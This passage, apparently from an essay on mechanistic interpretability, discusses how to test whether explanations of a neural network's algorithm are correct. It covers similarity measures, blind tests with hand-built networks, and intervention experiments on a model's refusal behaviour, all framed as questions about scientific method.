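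Sun and Toneva's method could distinguish networks that used different algorithms. Networks with the same algorithm were highly similar by their measure, which runs from 0 to 1. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. On the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. The result for the language models is less independent, because Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already found in them. The method also shows only whether two networks share an algorithm, not which algorithm they share.

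A stronger test would be blind. One group could build networks with known algorithms, including some that run two algorithms side by side, and mix them with networks that have random weights. Other teams, without knowing which was which, would explain each network and predict the effects of interventions on inputs they had not seen. If several teams independently found the right algorithms and reported none in the random networks, this would show that experiments can single out a mechanism, at least in networks like these. Hand-designed networks may be tidier than trained ones, so the result might not carry over to language models.

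The best experiment on a trained model is one for which rival explanations predict different results. Hodgkin and Huxley's voltage measurement tested Bernstein's account of the nerve impulse in this way. Two teams that explain a model's refusal differently could agree in advance on a change to some neurons that should end the refusal under one explanation but not the other. They should use activations that the model produces on ordinary inputs, so that neither explanation is supported by an effect that relies on a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

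If the teams could find no intervention on which they disagreed, their accounts might be two descriptions of one mechanism, just as "at least one but not both" and "neither none nor both" mean the same thing when applied to the two loans. A causal realist would not have to choose between them. The realist would face a harder problem if the two accounts clearly differed about what the neurons do, yet both kept passing every test by intervention that anyone could carry out. There might still be a fact about which was right, but nobody could use it to explain the decision.
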